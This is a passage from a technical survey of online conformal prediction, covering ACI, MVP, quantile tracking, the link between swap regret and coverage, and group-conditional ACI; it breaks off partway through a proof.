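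Unlike the exact learner, ACI compensates for misses that happen by chance. After ten misses in a row, its level is 0.045 higher, and it takes 90 hits to bring it back. During those rounds the sets are larger than they would otherwise have been, and the extra coverage offsets the earlier misses. Marginal coverage allows this because it depends only on the total number of misses.

Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, point out the cost: the chance of coverage in a particular round can be far from the target even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A rough calculation shows how far. If a level of $u$ gives a coverage probability of exactly $u$, the level varies around $1-\delta$ with a standard deviation of about

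$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\gamma\,\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

For a 90% target and $\gamma=0.005$, the standard deviation of coverage in a single round is 0.015, so coverage mostly lies between 87% and 93%. With $\gamma=0.05$, the standard deviation is almost 0.05.

A small step therefore keeps the sets steady, while a large one reacts faster and has a better marginal bound. Gibbs and Candès analysed this trade-off in a model where the environment moves randomly between states and the prediction model stays fixed. If $\Delta$ is the average change per round in the level that would give exactly the target coverage, their bound on the mean squared coverage error is smallest at a step of $\gamma=\sqrt{2\Delta}$. By this formula, a step of 0.005 suits an ideal level that moves by an average of 0.0000125 per round, or 0.066 in total over 5,283 rounds. The user doesn't know $\Delta$, so the formula can only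 guide the choice of step.

MVP's marginal guarantee is weaker than ACI's. With one group, 40 buckets and 5,283 rounds, the un-normalised bound without its smoothness term allows an error of 430 hits in a bucket. This allowance doubles when the number of rounds quadruples. If all the thresholds fall in one bucket, the bound allows a marginal error of eight percentage points, compared with 3.4 for ACI. If they spread over several buckets, the buckets' errors may add up.

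### Three comparisons on time series

Bastani and colleagues took the first task from the original ACI paper, in which a standard volatility model forecasts how much AMD's share price will vary each day between 2000 and 2020. The target coverage is 90%, and ACI uses $\gamma=0.005$ and a window of 100 past scores. The score is the forecast error divided by the forecast. Because it has no upper limit, they replaced each score $s$ with $s/(1+s)$ to fit it between 0 and 1. This rescaling affects MVP, whose buckets depend on the scale, but makes practically no difference to ACI, which uses only the order of the scores.

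Both methods came close to 90% coverage, and ACI was consistently a little closer. MVP's thresholds were steadier. They settled on a few values and moved to others once the scores had drifted far enough, while ACI's changed continually. Bastani and colleagues had expected both results, since ACI only has to meet the marginal target.

The second experiment uses 20 overlapping groups of trading days. Group 1 contains every day, group 2 every second day, group 3 every third, and so on. For each group, the experiment adds random noise to the returns on that group's days, with a spread based on the standard deviation of the original returns. Day 60 belongs to ten groups, so its return receives ten noise terms, while day 61 belongs only to group 1 and receives one.

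Over 20 trials, MVP's median coverage was close to 90% in every group. ACI's was close to 90% over all days but fell short on most of the other groups, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. Coverage varied little between trials, with the middle half spanning at most 0.7 points for MVP and three points for ACI in any group.

This result doesn't show a fault in ACI's guarantee, because ACI isn't given the groups. MVP does much better on the small groups than its theory guarantees. The un-normalised bound for 40 buckets allows an error of 558 hits, but group 20 has only about 264 days.

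The third experiment replaced the stock data with an artificial sequence of 5,283 scores that rise in equal steps from 0 to 0.5. The average interval width, taken as twice the threshold, was 0.526 for MVP and 1.839 for ACI.

MVP's average threshold was 0.263, about half a bucket above the average score of 0.25. ACI's threshold was at its maximum of 1 in most rounds and dropped to just below the current score in the others. Bastani and colleagues compare this to the uninformative strategy of mixing full and empty sets.

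### Moving the threshold itself

ACI's behaviour on the rising scores follows from its use of a quantile level. Every score in the window is smaller than the next score to arrive, so any level up to 1 produces a miss. After 23 misses the level passes 1, and the threshold jumps to the maximum. ACI then repeats a cycle of one miss and nine hits. This pattern implies a miss rate of 10.4% and an average width of 1.84, which agrees with the measured 1.839. A longer window would not help, because the highest past score would still be too low.

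The same gradient step can instead move the threshold directly:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t-\eta g_t.$$

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this rule quantile tracking. They show that ACI is a special case in which each score is replaced by its rank among past scores. They also note that ACI can return infinite sets after a run of misses, while the quantile tracker does not. For scores between 0 and 1, the proof above applies to quantile tracking almost unchanged, with the threshold in place of the level.

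On the rising sequence the tracker's behaviour can be worked out by hand. The scores rise by $0.5/5{,}282$, or about 0.000095, per round. To keep up, the threshold has to rise at the same average rate, so

$$\eta\,(\text{miss rate}-0.1)=0.000095.$$

With $\eta=0.005$ the miss rate is 11.9%. Relative to the next score, a hit lowers the threshold by about 0.0006 and a miss raises it by 0.0044. If the threshold starts at 0, it therefore stays between 0.0006 below the current score and 0.0044 above it.

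| Rule | Misses | Threshold relative to score | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI on a quantile level, $\gamma=0.005$ | 10.4% | just below it, or at the maximum of 1 | 1.84 |
| Threshold moved directly, $\eta=0.005$ | 11.9% | from 0.0006 below to 0.0044 above | 0.504 |
| Threshold moved directly, $\eta=0.05$ | 10.2% | from 0.005 below to 0.045 above | 0.540 |

With the small step, the tracker's intervals are narrower than MVP's average of 0.526, but it loses almost two points of coverage. With the larger step, coverage is 89.8% and the width is slightly above MVP's. A step of 0.05 isn't unusual for these data. Angelopoulos and colleagues typically set the step to a tenth of the largest recent score, and that rule would give a step of 0.05 at the end of the sequence.

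The tracker is even roughly threshold-calibrated here. It passes through the buckets one after another and misses at about the same rate in each, so with $\eta=0.005$ its coverage is near 88% in all of them. The huge intervals in the third experiment therefore come from taking quantiles of past scores, and a marginal method can avoid them.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap in two ways. First, the width $2q$ counts a full set as 2, but if the labels lie between 0 and 1, no interval within that range is longer than 1. Trimming the intervals to that range brings ACI's average width below 1 and leaves MVP's at 0.526 or less. Second, the ratio of the average widths has a limit when the number of buckets is fixed, although Bastani and colleagues say that ACI's intervals become arbitrarily worse than MVP's if the scores rise from 0 to a small enough maximum. With 40 buckets, MVP's smallest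 threshold above zero is about 0.025. To cover positive scores 90% of the time, it must use a threshold at least that large in 90% of rounds, so its average width is at least 0.045 and the ratio cannot go much beyond 40.

The criticism still applies to the tracker's guarantee, because a bound on marginal error alone cannot rule out the uninformative strategy. The tracker does well here because the scores rise slowly and regularly. It is also deterministic, so the adversary that defeats any deterministic choice of thresholds can still ruin its threshold calibration. In the earlier example with four buckets, the tracker's threshold would hover around 0.75. Every round in the third bucket would be a miss and every round in the fourth a hit, while marginal coverage would be 90%.

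Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, tested the criticism on real stock volatility data with DtACI, a version of ACI that tunes its own step size. They grouped the rounds by quantile level and measured coverage in each group. If the method got its coverage only by alternating between sets that were too large and too small, the high levels would overcover and the low levels would undercover. In most groups coverage was almost exactly 90%, and nearly all the error bars included 90%. The error bars are not strict confidence intervals, because the data shift over time. The test also offers only indirect support for plain ACI, because it used DtACI. Still, the result indicates that the behaviour on the rising sequence isn't typical of volatility forecasts.

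### The case against MVP

MVP may react slowly when the data change, because its threshold moves to another boundary only when a bucket score changes sign. If a bucket has 50 surplus hits and there is only one group, it takes 56 misses in that bucket to make its score negative, however long ago the hits occurred. The tracker and ACI also accumulate all their past errors, since their current level is the starting level minus $\gamma$ times the sum of the gradients, but any change in that sum moves the level immediately.

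In 2022 Gibbs and Candès compared DtACI with MVP and with AgACI, another method that combines several step sizes. They used a version of MVP without groups and gave it the ranks of the scores, so all three methods chose a quantile level. The simulated labels came from a normal distribution whose mean was constant, drifted smoothly, or swung back and forth with an amplitude that jumped from 0.075 to 1.5 and back. They ran 100 trials of each setting.

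With a constant mean, MVP did slightly better than DtACI, which keeps making small adjustments. When the mean moved, MVP barely adjusted. On four stocks, MVP's coverage over windows of 500 trading days was often nearly identical to that of a baseline with a fixed quantile level. On forecasts of COVID-19 cases in four urban counties, its coverage was inconsistent. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, also describe MVP as unable to react quickly to changes in the data.

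Part of the reason is how multivalid coverage is defined, not how fast the algorithm is. Suppose the mean spends half its time at 1.5 and half at $-1.5$, and the prediction set contains all values up to a threshold. A constant threshold of 2.34 covers 80% of the labels when the mean is 1.5 and practically all of them when it is $-1.5$. Overall coverage is 90% and the threshold stays in one bucket, so MVP has no error to correct.

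A user can name time periods as groups, much as Bastani and colleagues did with trading days. But the periods must be known in advance, and a quarter has only about 63 trading days, too few for MVP's bounds to be informative. The rising sequence was an easier test of adaptation because the scores never returned to a bucket with an old record.

There is also some evidence that ACI adapts quickly. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the 2020 American presidential election, predicting the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties. They ordered the counties from the eastern to the western time zones, and randomly within each zone. A method with a fixed quantile level undercovered badly when the time zone changed. ACI kept coverage near 90% over windows of 300 counties, with deviations about as large as those of independent coin tosses.

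### Adapting the step size and covering time windows

Most successors of ACI try to remove the choice of $\gamma$ or to control coverage over shorter periods. DtACI runs several copies of ACI, eight in the experiments of Gibbs and Candès, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. It weights the copies by their pinball loss, with more emphasis on recent rounds. Its theorem bounds how much its average loss over any window of a chosen length can exceed that of the best moving sequence of levels for that window. Long-run coverage may be slightly off target unless the weighting parameters shrink over time, though the bias was negligible in their examples.

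*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) introduces two further methods, SF-OGD and SAOCP. SF-OGD divides its step by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients. Its marginal error is at most of order $t^{-1/4}\log t$ for any data, a slower rate than ACI's. SAOCP combines many copies of SF-OGD. It starts a new copy every round and gives each a limited lifetime, so that newer copies can take over after an abrupt change (*AdaptiveConformal*, 2023). Under mild conditions on the score distributions, SAOCP has approximately correct coverage on every time interval.

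Gradually shrinking the step addresses the opposite problem, fluctuation on stable data. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with a fixed step, the method returns empty or full sets infinitely often on independent data. Such sets can still be rare. In the rough calculation above, with $\gamma=0.005$, the method returns a full set only when the level is more than six standard deviations above its mean. With suitably decaying steps, the threshold converges to the correct quantile on independent data, and long-run coverage still holds against an adversary.

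Recent work finds that the step size still affects efficiency, meaning the size of the sets at a given coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes ACI's performance as highly sensitive to $\gamma$ and its adaptation as slow when $\gamma$ is too small. Threshold tracking can also be combined with a second model that predicts the next score. On half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this combination followed the daily pattern closely, while ACI produced some excessively large or infinite sets. They warn that gains this large require an imperfect forecaster, as theirs was.

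*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several such controllers, because a single configuration affects both the response to misses and the interval width. Humbert and colleagues show that ACI with decaying steps can approach the best possible rule if the prediction model keeps improving and the data satisfy regularity conditions. These methods do not solve the group problem, because they still have a single marginal target.

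### ACI and MVP side by side

The comparison below refers to plain ACI with a fixed step and to MVP with the un-normalised bucket score.

| | ACI | MVP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the scores | None | Smooth distribution in every round, or added noise |
| What the adversary may see | Everything, including the current threshold | Everything except the random choice of threshold |
| Marginal coverage error | At most $(\max\{u_1,1-u_1\}+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ in every run | Of order $\sqrt{\log(\lvert\mathcal{G}\rvert m)/T}$ in expectation if all thresholds share a bucket, plus $\rho$ |
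| Coverage at each threshold | No guarantee | Approaches the target in buckets that keep receiving a fixed share of rounds |
| Coverage in each group | No guarantee | Approaches the target for each named group, under the same condition on its buckets |
| Choices for the user | Step size and window of past scores | Groups, number of buckets, grid and learning rate |
| Storage | One level and the window of scores | Two numbers per group-bucket pair |
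| Work per round | One quantile and one addition | Proportional to $m$ times the number of groups containing the example |
| Response to change | Set by the step size | Depends on the surplus or deficit already recorded in the buckets |

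## Why low regret does not ensure coverage and low swap regret does

ACI is gradient descent on the pinball loss, so it has low regret, a standard guarantee in online learning. The coverage proof for ACI does not use this guarantee, and Ramalingam and colleagues asked whether low regret would have been enough. Low regret does not ensure coverage, but low swap regret, which compares the learner with a different set of alternatives, does.

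External regret compares the learner with the best single threshold in hindsight:

$$R_{\text{ext}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(q_t,s_t)-\min_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(q,s_t).$$

Swap regret compares it with its own thresholds after a consistent replacement. A swap function $\phi$ might turn every 0.4 into 0.5 and leave all other thresholds alone. The swap regret is the saving from the best such function:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell(q_t,s_t)-\ell(\phi(q_t),s_t)\Big).$$

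Replacing every threshold with the same value is one possible swap, so swap regret is at least as large as external regret. Regret is low if its average over $T$ rounds goes to zero or below as $T$ grows.

### Low regret with no coverage at all

Ramalingam and colleagues give a counterexample with a coverage target of 50%. The score is 0.5 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the learner plays 0.4 and 0.9, respectively.

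| Rounds | Score | Learner's threshold | Learner's loss | Loss of a fixed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Even | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.125 |

Every fixed threshold between 0.5 and 1 has the same average loss of 0.125, and no other does better. The learner's external regret is therefore $-0.075T$, which is better than zero, yet its sets never contain the true label. (The paper prints losses of 0.1 and 0.25. These are the absolute errors, twice the pinball losses, and the comparison comes out the same.)

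The example doesn't depend on the 50% target or on scores that take only two values. For a 90% target, thresholds of 0.48 and 0.98 have a loss of 0.018 per round, while the best fixed threshold, 1, has an average loss of 0.025. If the scores are uniform between 0.5 and 0.6 in odd rounds and between 0.9 and 1 in even rounds, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 again give a regret of $-0.075T$ at the 50% target, with no coverage.

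A regret bound alone can't prove coverage. A learner that sets its threshold just below each score can have lower pinball loss than every constant threshold, because the loss depends on the distance by which it misses, and that distance is small. But the learner misses every time, and coverage depends only on how often it misses. Gradient descent with a fixed step does not behave like this, and the example doesn't show that any other particular algorithm does.

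Correct coverage doesn't imply low regret either. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and a learner with a 90% target uses the cheating strategy of full and empty sets. Its average loss is 0.09, while the fixed threshold 0.9 has an average loss of 0.045. The learner therefore has correct coverage but regret of $0.045T$. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues describe the same separation for general losses, where neither low regret nor a small average gradient implies the other.

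*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that strongly adaptive methods such as SAOCP bound the regret on every time interval, but that even this bound does not directly imply coverage.

### Independent data, with and without context

Low external regret is enough in one setting, where the scores are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the learner sees no features. The learner must then choose each threshold without any information about the coming score, so no threshold can have a lower expected loss than the true quantile. Each departure from the quantile adds to the expected regret, so low regret keeps most thresholds close to it. Ramalingam and colleagues use this to bound the marginal coverage error by a term of order $\sqrt{R_{\text{ext}}/T}$ plus sampling noise. A regret of order $\sqrt T$ gives an error of order $T^{-1/4}$.

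This argument fails when the learner sees features, because the threshold can then carry information about the score. Suppose each example is equally likely to be type A, with score 0.5, or type B, with score 1. The examples are drawn independently from one distribution, but a learner that plays 0.4 for type A and 0.9 for type B reproduces the counterexample in random order.

This matters for group coverage because a method that controls regret within groups needs each example's group memberships as input. If A and B are named groups, the regret within each exposes the problem, since a fixed 0.5 would have had no loss on type A. But the user may have named only the whole population, or the learner may react to some other feature that no group captures. The learner can therefore have low external regret on every named group and zero coverage in all of them.

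### The equivalence with swap regret

In the counterexample, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would have removed all the loss, so the swap regret is $0.05T$. Swap regret reflects the coverage failure because it compares each threshold the learner used with a fixed alternative, over only the rounds in which the learner used that threshold.

Let the learner choose from the grid $0,1/m,\dots,1$, and take the $n_i$ rounds in which it played $q_i$. Let $F_i(q)$ be the share of scores in these rounds that are at most $q$. As a function of $q$, the average pinball loss over these rounds has slope $F_i(q)-(1-\delta)$. At $q_i$ the slope is the coverage error on these rounds,

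$$e_i=F_i(q_i)-(1-\delta).$$

If $e_i$ is negative, the loss is still falling at $q_i$ and a higher threshold would have done better, while if $e_i$ is positive, a lower one would have. Only when $q_i$ has the right coverage would no other threshold have done better. When thresholds vary from round to round, the average gradient is no longer the slope of the loss for any single constant threshold, so low external regret does not ensure the right coverage.

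The size of the gain depends on how densely the scores lie. Suppose an interval of length $h$ never holds more than a share $\lambda h$ of the scores in these rounds. The slope then changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of $q$, so it needs a distance of at least $|e_i|/\lambda$ to reach zero. The gain per round is at least the area of a triangle with this base and height $|e_i|$, which is $e_i^2/(2\lambda)$. If $R_i$ is the part of the swap regret that comes from $q_i$, then

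$$|e_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda R_i}{n_i}}.$$

For uniform scores, $\lambda$ is 1. A threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9 gives a coverage error of ten percentage points, and the formula gives an excess loss of 0.005 per round. This matches the difference between the exact average losses, 0.05 and 0.045.

In the other direction, suppose that every such interval also holds at least a share $\lambda_{\min}h$. The best threshold is then at most $|e_i|/\lambda_{\min}$ away, and

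$$R_i\le\frac{n_i e_i^2}{2\lambda_{\min}}.$$

Small coverage errors therefore imply small swap regret. Ramalingam and colleagues prove both directions, with somewhat different constants and extra terms for the grid. The same argument applies to the rounds that belong to a group $G$ and have threshold $q_i$. Group-conditional swap regret is the largest swap regret over the groups, where each group has its own swap function. Under the same smoothness condition, low group-conditional swap regret is equivalent to multivalid coverage, defined here with exact threshold values instead of buckets.

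### How much smoothness the theorem needs

The theorem by Ramalingam and colleagues bounds the error at each threshold by

$$|e_i|\le\frac{\rho}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{m}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{2R_{\text{swap}}}{\lambda_{\min}n_i}},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest share of scores in a very short interval. The printed statement leaves out the $\lambda$ in front of the root, although the proof arrives at it. Since $\lambda$ is at least 1, the printed bound is too optimistic unless the scores are spread evenly.

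MVP needs smoothness only from the distribution that the adversary chooses in each round, and only as an upper limit. The condition here applies to the realised scores on the rounds of each threshold, and it includes a lower limit over the whole range. If the short intervals have length 0.01, every such interval between 0 and 1 must contain some scores from the rounds of every threshold, so a threshold with fewer than about a hundred rounds can't satisfy the condition.

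A learner that adapts well also violates it. In the experiment with steadily rising scores, a learner that keeps up plays 0.25 only when the scores are near 0.25, so those rounds have no scores near 0.1 or 0.9. Adding a little noise to the scores, which was enough to give MVP its smoothness, doesn't fill these gaps.

The lower limit matters less than the theorem suggests. The triangle argument from regret to coverage uses only the upper limit $\lambda$. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023) used a similar area argument earlier, in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, assuming only that the score distribution is Lipschitz. From coverage to regret, the lower limit improves the rate but isn't necessary. Moving a threshold saves at most the slope times the distance moved, and that distance is at most 1, so $R_i\le n_i|e_i|$ for any scores.

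The upper limit on the density is necessary. If the score is always 0.4, a threshold of 0.399 has zero coverage but a loss of only 0.0009 per round at the 90% target. Hu, Luo and colleagues state more generally that no strictly increasing, invertible function of the swap regret, for any loss, can bound the squared calibration error for quantiles. For this reason, they call the approach through swap regret futile. The positive theorem doesn't conflict with this result because it limits the density in advance.

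The grid creates a similar problem. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, consider a learner that predicts medians from a fixed finite set of values. If the scores are uniform between two neighbouring values, each value covers either all of the scores or none, so the coverage error is 50 percentage points whichever value the learner predicts. On a grid with spacing $1/m$, these scores have density $m$, so the term $\lambda/m$ in the theorem is 1 and the bound allows any error. MVP handles this case because its definition pools all the thresholds in a bucket, so their errors can cancel.

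### What the conversion costs

The square root makes the route from regret to coverage slow. A typical swap-regret bound grows like $\sqrt T$, which leads to a coverage error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt T}{n_i}}.$$

Ignoring logarithms and smoothness, MVP's un-normalised bound is $\sqrt T/n_i$, and the conversion replaces it with its square root. With 20,000 rounds, all at one threshold, $\lambda=1$ and other constants set to 1, the direct bound is 0.7 percentage points and the converted bound is 12. For a threshold that keeps a fixed share of the rounds, the converted bound falls like $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds instead of four.

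Going from coverage to regret has the opposite effect, because the coverage errors are squared. For smooth scores, Hu, Luo and colleagues keep the sum of $n_ie_i^2$ over all thresholds to order $T^{1/3}$. If the density is also bounded below, the swap regret is of the same order. This rate is impossible without smoothness. Hu, Schneider and Wu show that any method that predicts medians has swap regret of order $\sqrt T$ on fair coin tosses with outcomes 0 and 1, because the best constant in hindsight benefits from chance fluctuations.

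A user who only wants coverage therefore does better with a method that targets coverage errors directly. But low swap regret is useful in its own right, because it remains attainable when no threshold has the right coverage. If the score is always 0.4, for example, low swap regret still keeps the thresholds close to 0.4 on average and rules out the mixture of full and empty sets.

### Reducing swap regret to external regret

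Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, showed how to build a swap-regret algorithm from ordinary regret algorithms. For threshold selection, the learner keeps one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each possible threshold. The copy for $q_i$ learns what to play instead of $q_i$. In each round it proposes a probability $A_{ij}$ for every replacement $q_j$. The learner then finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy

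$$p_j=\sum_i p_iA_{ij}\quad\text{for every } j,$$

and draws its threshold from $p$. After the round it charges copy $i$ the fraction $p_i$ of the losses.

With two thresholds, suppose the copy for 0.4 assigns probability 0.7 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5, while the copy for 0.5 assigns probability 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.5. The stationary distribution $p$ then puts probability 0.25 on 0.4 and 0.75 on 0.5, since $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0.1=0.25$. Drawing a threshold from $p$ is therefore equivalent to choosing a copy according to $p$ and drawing from that copy's distribution. The learner's losses thus equal the combined losses of the copies, and each copy's regret guarantee ensures that no constant replacement for its threshold would have been much better.

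The learner can use the score to compute the pinball loss of every threshold, not only the one it played, so all copies can learn in every round. With $k$ thresholds, the swap regret is of order $\sqrt{kT\log k}$. The learner must again randomize because, as Hu, Schneider and Wu note, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee sublinear swap regret.

The $\sqrt k$ factor is a problem if the alternatives include thresholds between the grid points. Optimally balancing rounding error against regret on the grid gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Hu, Schneider and Wu reduce this to order $\sqrt T\log T$ for every Lipschitz convex loss, including the pinball loss, by using grids of several widths at once. When the adversary's distribution is narrow, sampling noise is small and the learner can use a fine grid. Rounding matters less for a wide distribution, so the learner can use a coarse grid, which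 gives it more rounds per threshold. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs no smoothness, but turning its regret bound into a coverage guarantee still requires smoothness.

### Many objectives at once

Group coverage adds requirements in every round. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for such problems. In each round, the learner's action and the adversary's reply produce $d$ losses, and the learner tries to keep the largest of the $d$ running totals small. The learner's benchmark is the value of the game if, in every round, the adversary had to reveal its choice before the learner acted.

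The learner gives each objective a weight that grows exponentially with its running total, then plays the action that minimises the worst possible weighted sum. With $d$ objectives over $T$ rounds, the largest total exceeds the benchmark by order $\sqrt{T\log d}$, so the bound grows slowly as objectives are added.

If each group-bucket pair has two objectives, its coverage error and the negative of that error, then the weighted sum of the objectives in a bucket is MVP's un-normalised bucket score times $g_t$, up to scaling. MVP's coin toss therefore solves, almost exactly and in closed form, the minimax problem that the general method would otherwise solve numerically. The benchmark is at most $\rho$ per round, because a learner that knows the score distribution can choose a threshold with almost the right coverage when that distribution is smooth.

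Group-conditional swap regret has one objective for each combination of group, threshold $q_i$ and replacement $q_j$, which measures the loss saved by replacing $q_i with $q_j$ on that group. A learner that knew the score distribution would play the threshold with the lowest expected loss, so no replacement would lower that loss. The benchmark is therefore at most zero, even without a smoothness assumption. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, use the same framework to calibrate any property that minimises an expected loss, such as a quantile.

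### Predicting a vector and then acting on it

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same guarantees by a different method. Its algorithm predicts a vector, and the user acts as if the prediction were correct. Full calibration would require the predictions to be correct on average for every vector the algorithm might predict. With ten labels and probabilities rounded to tenths, there are already 92,378 such vectors. The algorithm instead ensures that its predictions are correct on average only on a list of events that matter to the user.

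An event may depend on the features and the prediction. If an event occurs in $n$ rounds, the average prediction in those rounds differs from the average outcome by order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The running time per round is polynomial in the dimension, the number of events and the number of rounds so far.

To obtain low swap regret, the learner predicts a vector containing the pinball loss of every threshold and plays the threshold with the smallest predicted loss. Each event consists of the rounds on which the learner plays a given threshold $q_i$. The predicted losses are right on average over those rounds, and $q_i$ has the smallest predicted loss on each of them, so no other threshold has a much smaller average loss there. Combining each event with each group gives group-conditional swap regret. The regret at $q_i$ is then of order $\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_i$ counts only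 the rounds on which the learner plays $q_i$. Converting this regret bound into a coverage bound gives a coverage error of order $n_i^{-1/4}$.

For classification, the same algorithm doesn't need a nonconformity score. It predicts a probability for every label, and a rule turns the probabilities into a set, such as the smallest set with a total of at least 90%. For the photograph with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06, this set contains the two squirrels. The events are "the rule includes label $y$", so on the rounds when fox squirrel is in the set, its average predicted probability must match the share of those rounds in which it was the true label. Adding this up over all labels makes actual coverage match the average total probability of the sets. That average can exceed 90% because the rule can only add whole labels. If it is 93%, coverage is close to 93%, not 90%.

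Other events give other guarantees:

- "The set has two labels and includes $y$" gives correct coverage among sets of two labels. Noarov and colleagues present this as the first guarantee of coverage for each set size against an adversary.
- "The example belongs to $G$ and the set includes $y$" gives it within each group.
- An event can also include the action that someone takes on the prediction. If a doctor orders a scan whenever the predicted risk of a tumour exceeds 20%, coverage can hold separately for patients with and without a scan.

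The same vector of probabilities can be used for several rules at once, such as an 80% rule and a 95% rule, but small errors on many labels add up. With $d$ labels and sets of average size $k$, the stated rate gives a coverage error of order $\sqrt{dk/T}$. For 100 labels, three labels per set and 20,000 rounds, this is 12 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Other kinds of regret that imply coverage

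Work from 2026 keeps the link between regret and coverage but changes the definition of regret or the loss. For marginal coverage, Liu and colleagues use linearised regret, which replaces each loss by its tangent line at the learner's threshold:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(q_t-u)\le B(u)\quad\text{for every real number } u.$$

In the counterexample, every $g_t$ is $-0.5$ and the average threshold is 0.65. The ordinary regret is negative, but the linearised regret against $u=1$ is $0.175T$ and grows as $u$ increases. The alternatives $u$ have to include values far outside the range of the scores. A small bound on the linearised regret against all of them forces the sum of the $g_t$ to be small, because otherwise a large $u$ of the right sign would violate the bound.

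For gradient descent with step $\eta$, starting at 0, $B(u)$ is at most $u^2/(2\eta)+\eta T/2$. Choosing the best $u$ then gives

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\right|\le\sqrt{T\left(1+\frac{2(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)}.$$

With $\eta=1$, a 90% target and 5,283 rounds, the bound is 122 hits, or 2.3 percentage points. Adding up the updates, as in the proof for ACI, gives a bound of two hits for the same method. The general argument gives a much looser bound here, but it applies to any algorithm with a linearised regret bound.

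*A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) extends the result to several targets at once, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. After each update, they adjust the thresholds so that a higher target never has a smaller set, and prove that this doesn't increase the regret bound. For $d$ targets, the coverage error of two of their algorithms scales as $\sqrt{\log d}$, compared with $\sqrt d$ in earlier work. The guarantee is for each target's coverage over all rounds, not for its coverage within each group or at each threshold.

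With a different loss, low regret can also ensure coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a learner that sees only part of the feedback and treats each threshold as an arm of a slot machine. With its loss, any learner with sublinear regret reaches the target coverage in the long run. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* uses a reward that is zero whenever the set misses the label and at most 1 otherwise. If the regret for this reward is at most $N$, coverage is at least the target minus $N/T$. This guarantee is one-sided, so it permits overcoverage, which multivalid methods count as an error.

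## Gradient methods for group coverage without threshold calibration

The coverage proof for ACI sums the updates and shows that the parameter cannot have moved far. Ramalingam and colleagues extend this argument from one parameter to one parameter per group. Their algorithm, group conditional ACI (GCACI), covers every named group at the target rate in the long run, even when groups overlap. It needs no buckets, randomness or smoothness assumption, but it does not guarantee coverage at each threshold.

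### One parameter per group

GCACI keeps a number $\theta_G$ for each of $k$ groups, starting at 0. The threshold is the sum of the parameters of the groups that contain the example:

$$q_t=\sum_{G:\;x_t\in G}\theta_{t,G}.$$

After the score arrives, each of these parameters takes the same gradient step, and the others stay where they are:

$$\theta_{t+1,G}=\theta_{t,G}-\eta g_t\quad\text{if } x_t\in G.$$

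Suppose the parameters are 0.30 for everyone, 0.10 for older people and $-0.05$ for women. An older woman gets a threshold of 0.35, an older man 0.40 and a younger man 0.30. With $\eta=0.1$ and a 90% target, a miss on the older woman raises all three parameters by 0.09. The next older woman then gets 0.62, while a younger man, who shares only the "everyone" group with her, gets 0.39. A hit would have lowered each of the three parameters by 0.01.

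The threshold can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The prediction set is empty if the threshold is below 0 and contains every label if it is 1 or higher. An example that belongs to no group gets a threshold of 0, so the user should normally include the whole population as a group. Group membership can depend on past rounds as well as on the features, provided the learner knows it before setting the threshold. For example, a group can consist of the rounds in which the previous prediction set missed the true label.

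### From parameters to coverage

Adding up the updates for one group gives

$$\theta_{T+1,G}=-\eta\sum_{t\le T:\;x_t\in G}g_t.$$

The sum on the right is the group's coverage error in hits. If $T_G$ is the number of rounds in the group, then

$$\left|\text{coverage of }G-(1-\delta)\right|=\frac{|\theta_{T+1,G}|}{\eta T_G}.$$

With $\eta=1$ and 2,000 rounds, a final parameter of 1.9 means a coverage error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The remaining step is to limit the size of the parameters.

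Bounding the parameters is easy if groups don't overlap. Each parameter is then the threshold for its own group, and the argument for ACI keeps it between $-\eta\delta$ and $1+\eta(1-\delta)$. If groups overlap, their parameters can offset each other. Parameters of 50 for one group and $-49.5$ for another give their common members a reasonable threshold of 0.5, although both groups have large coverage errors.

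The proof therefore follows the sum of the squared parameters, $\|\theta_t\|^2$. If $k_t$ groups contain the example, one update changes it by

$$-2\eta g_tq_t+\eta^2g_t^2k_t.$$

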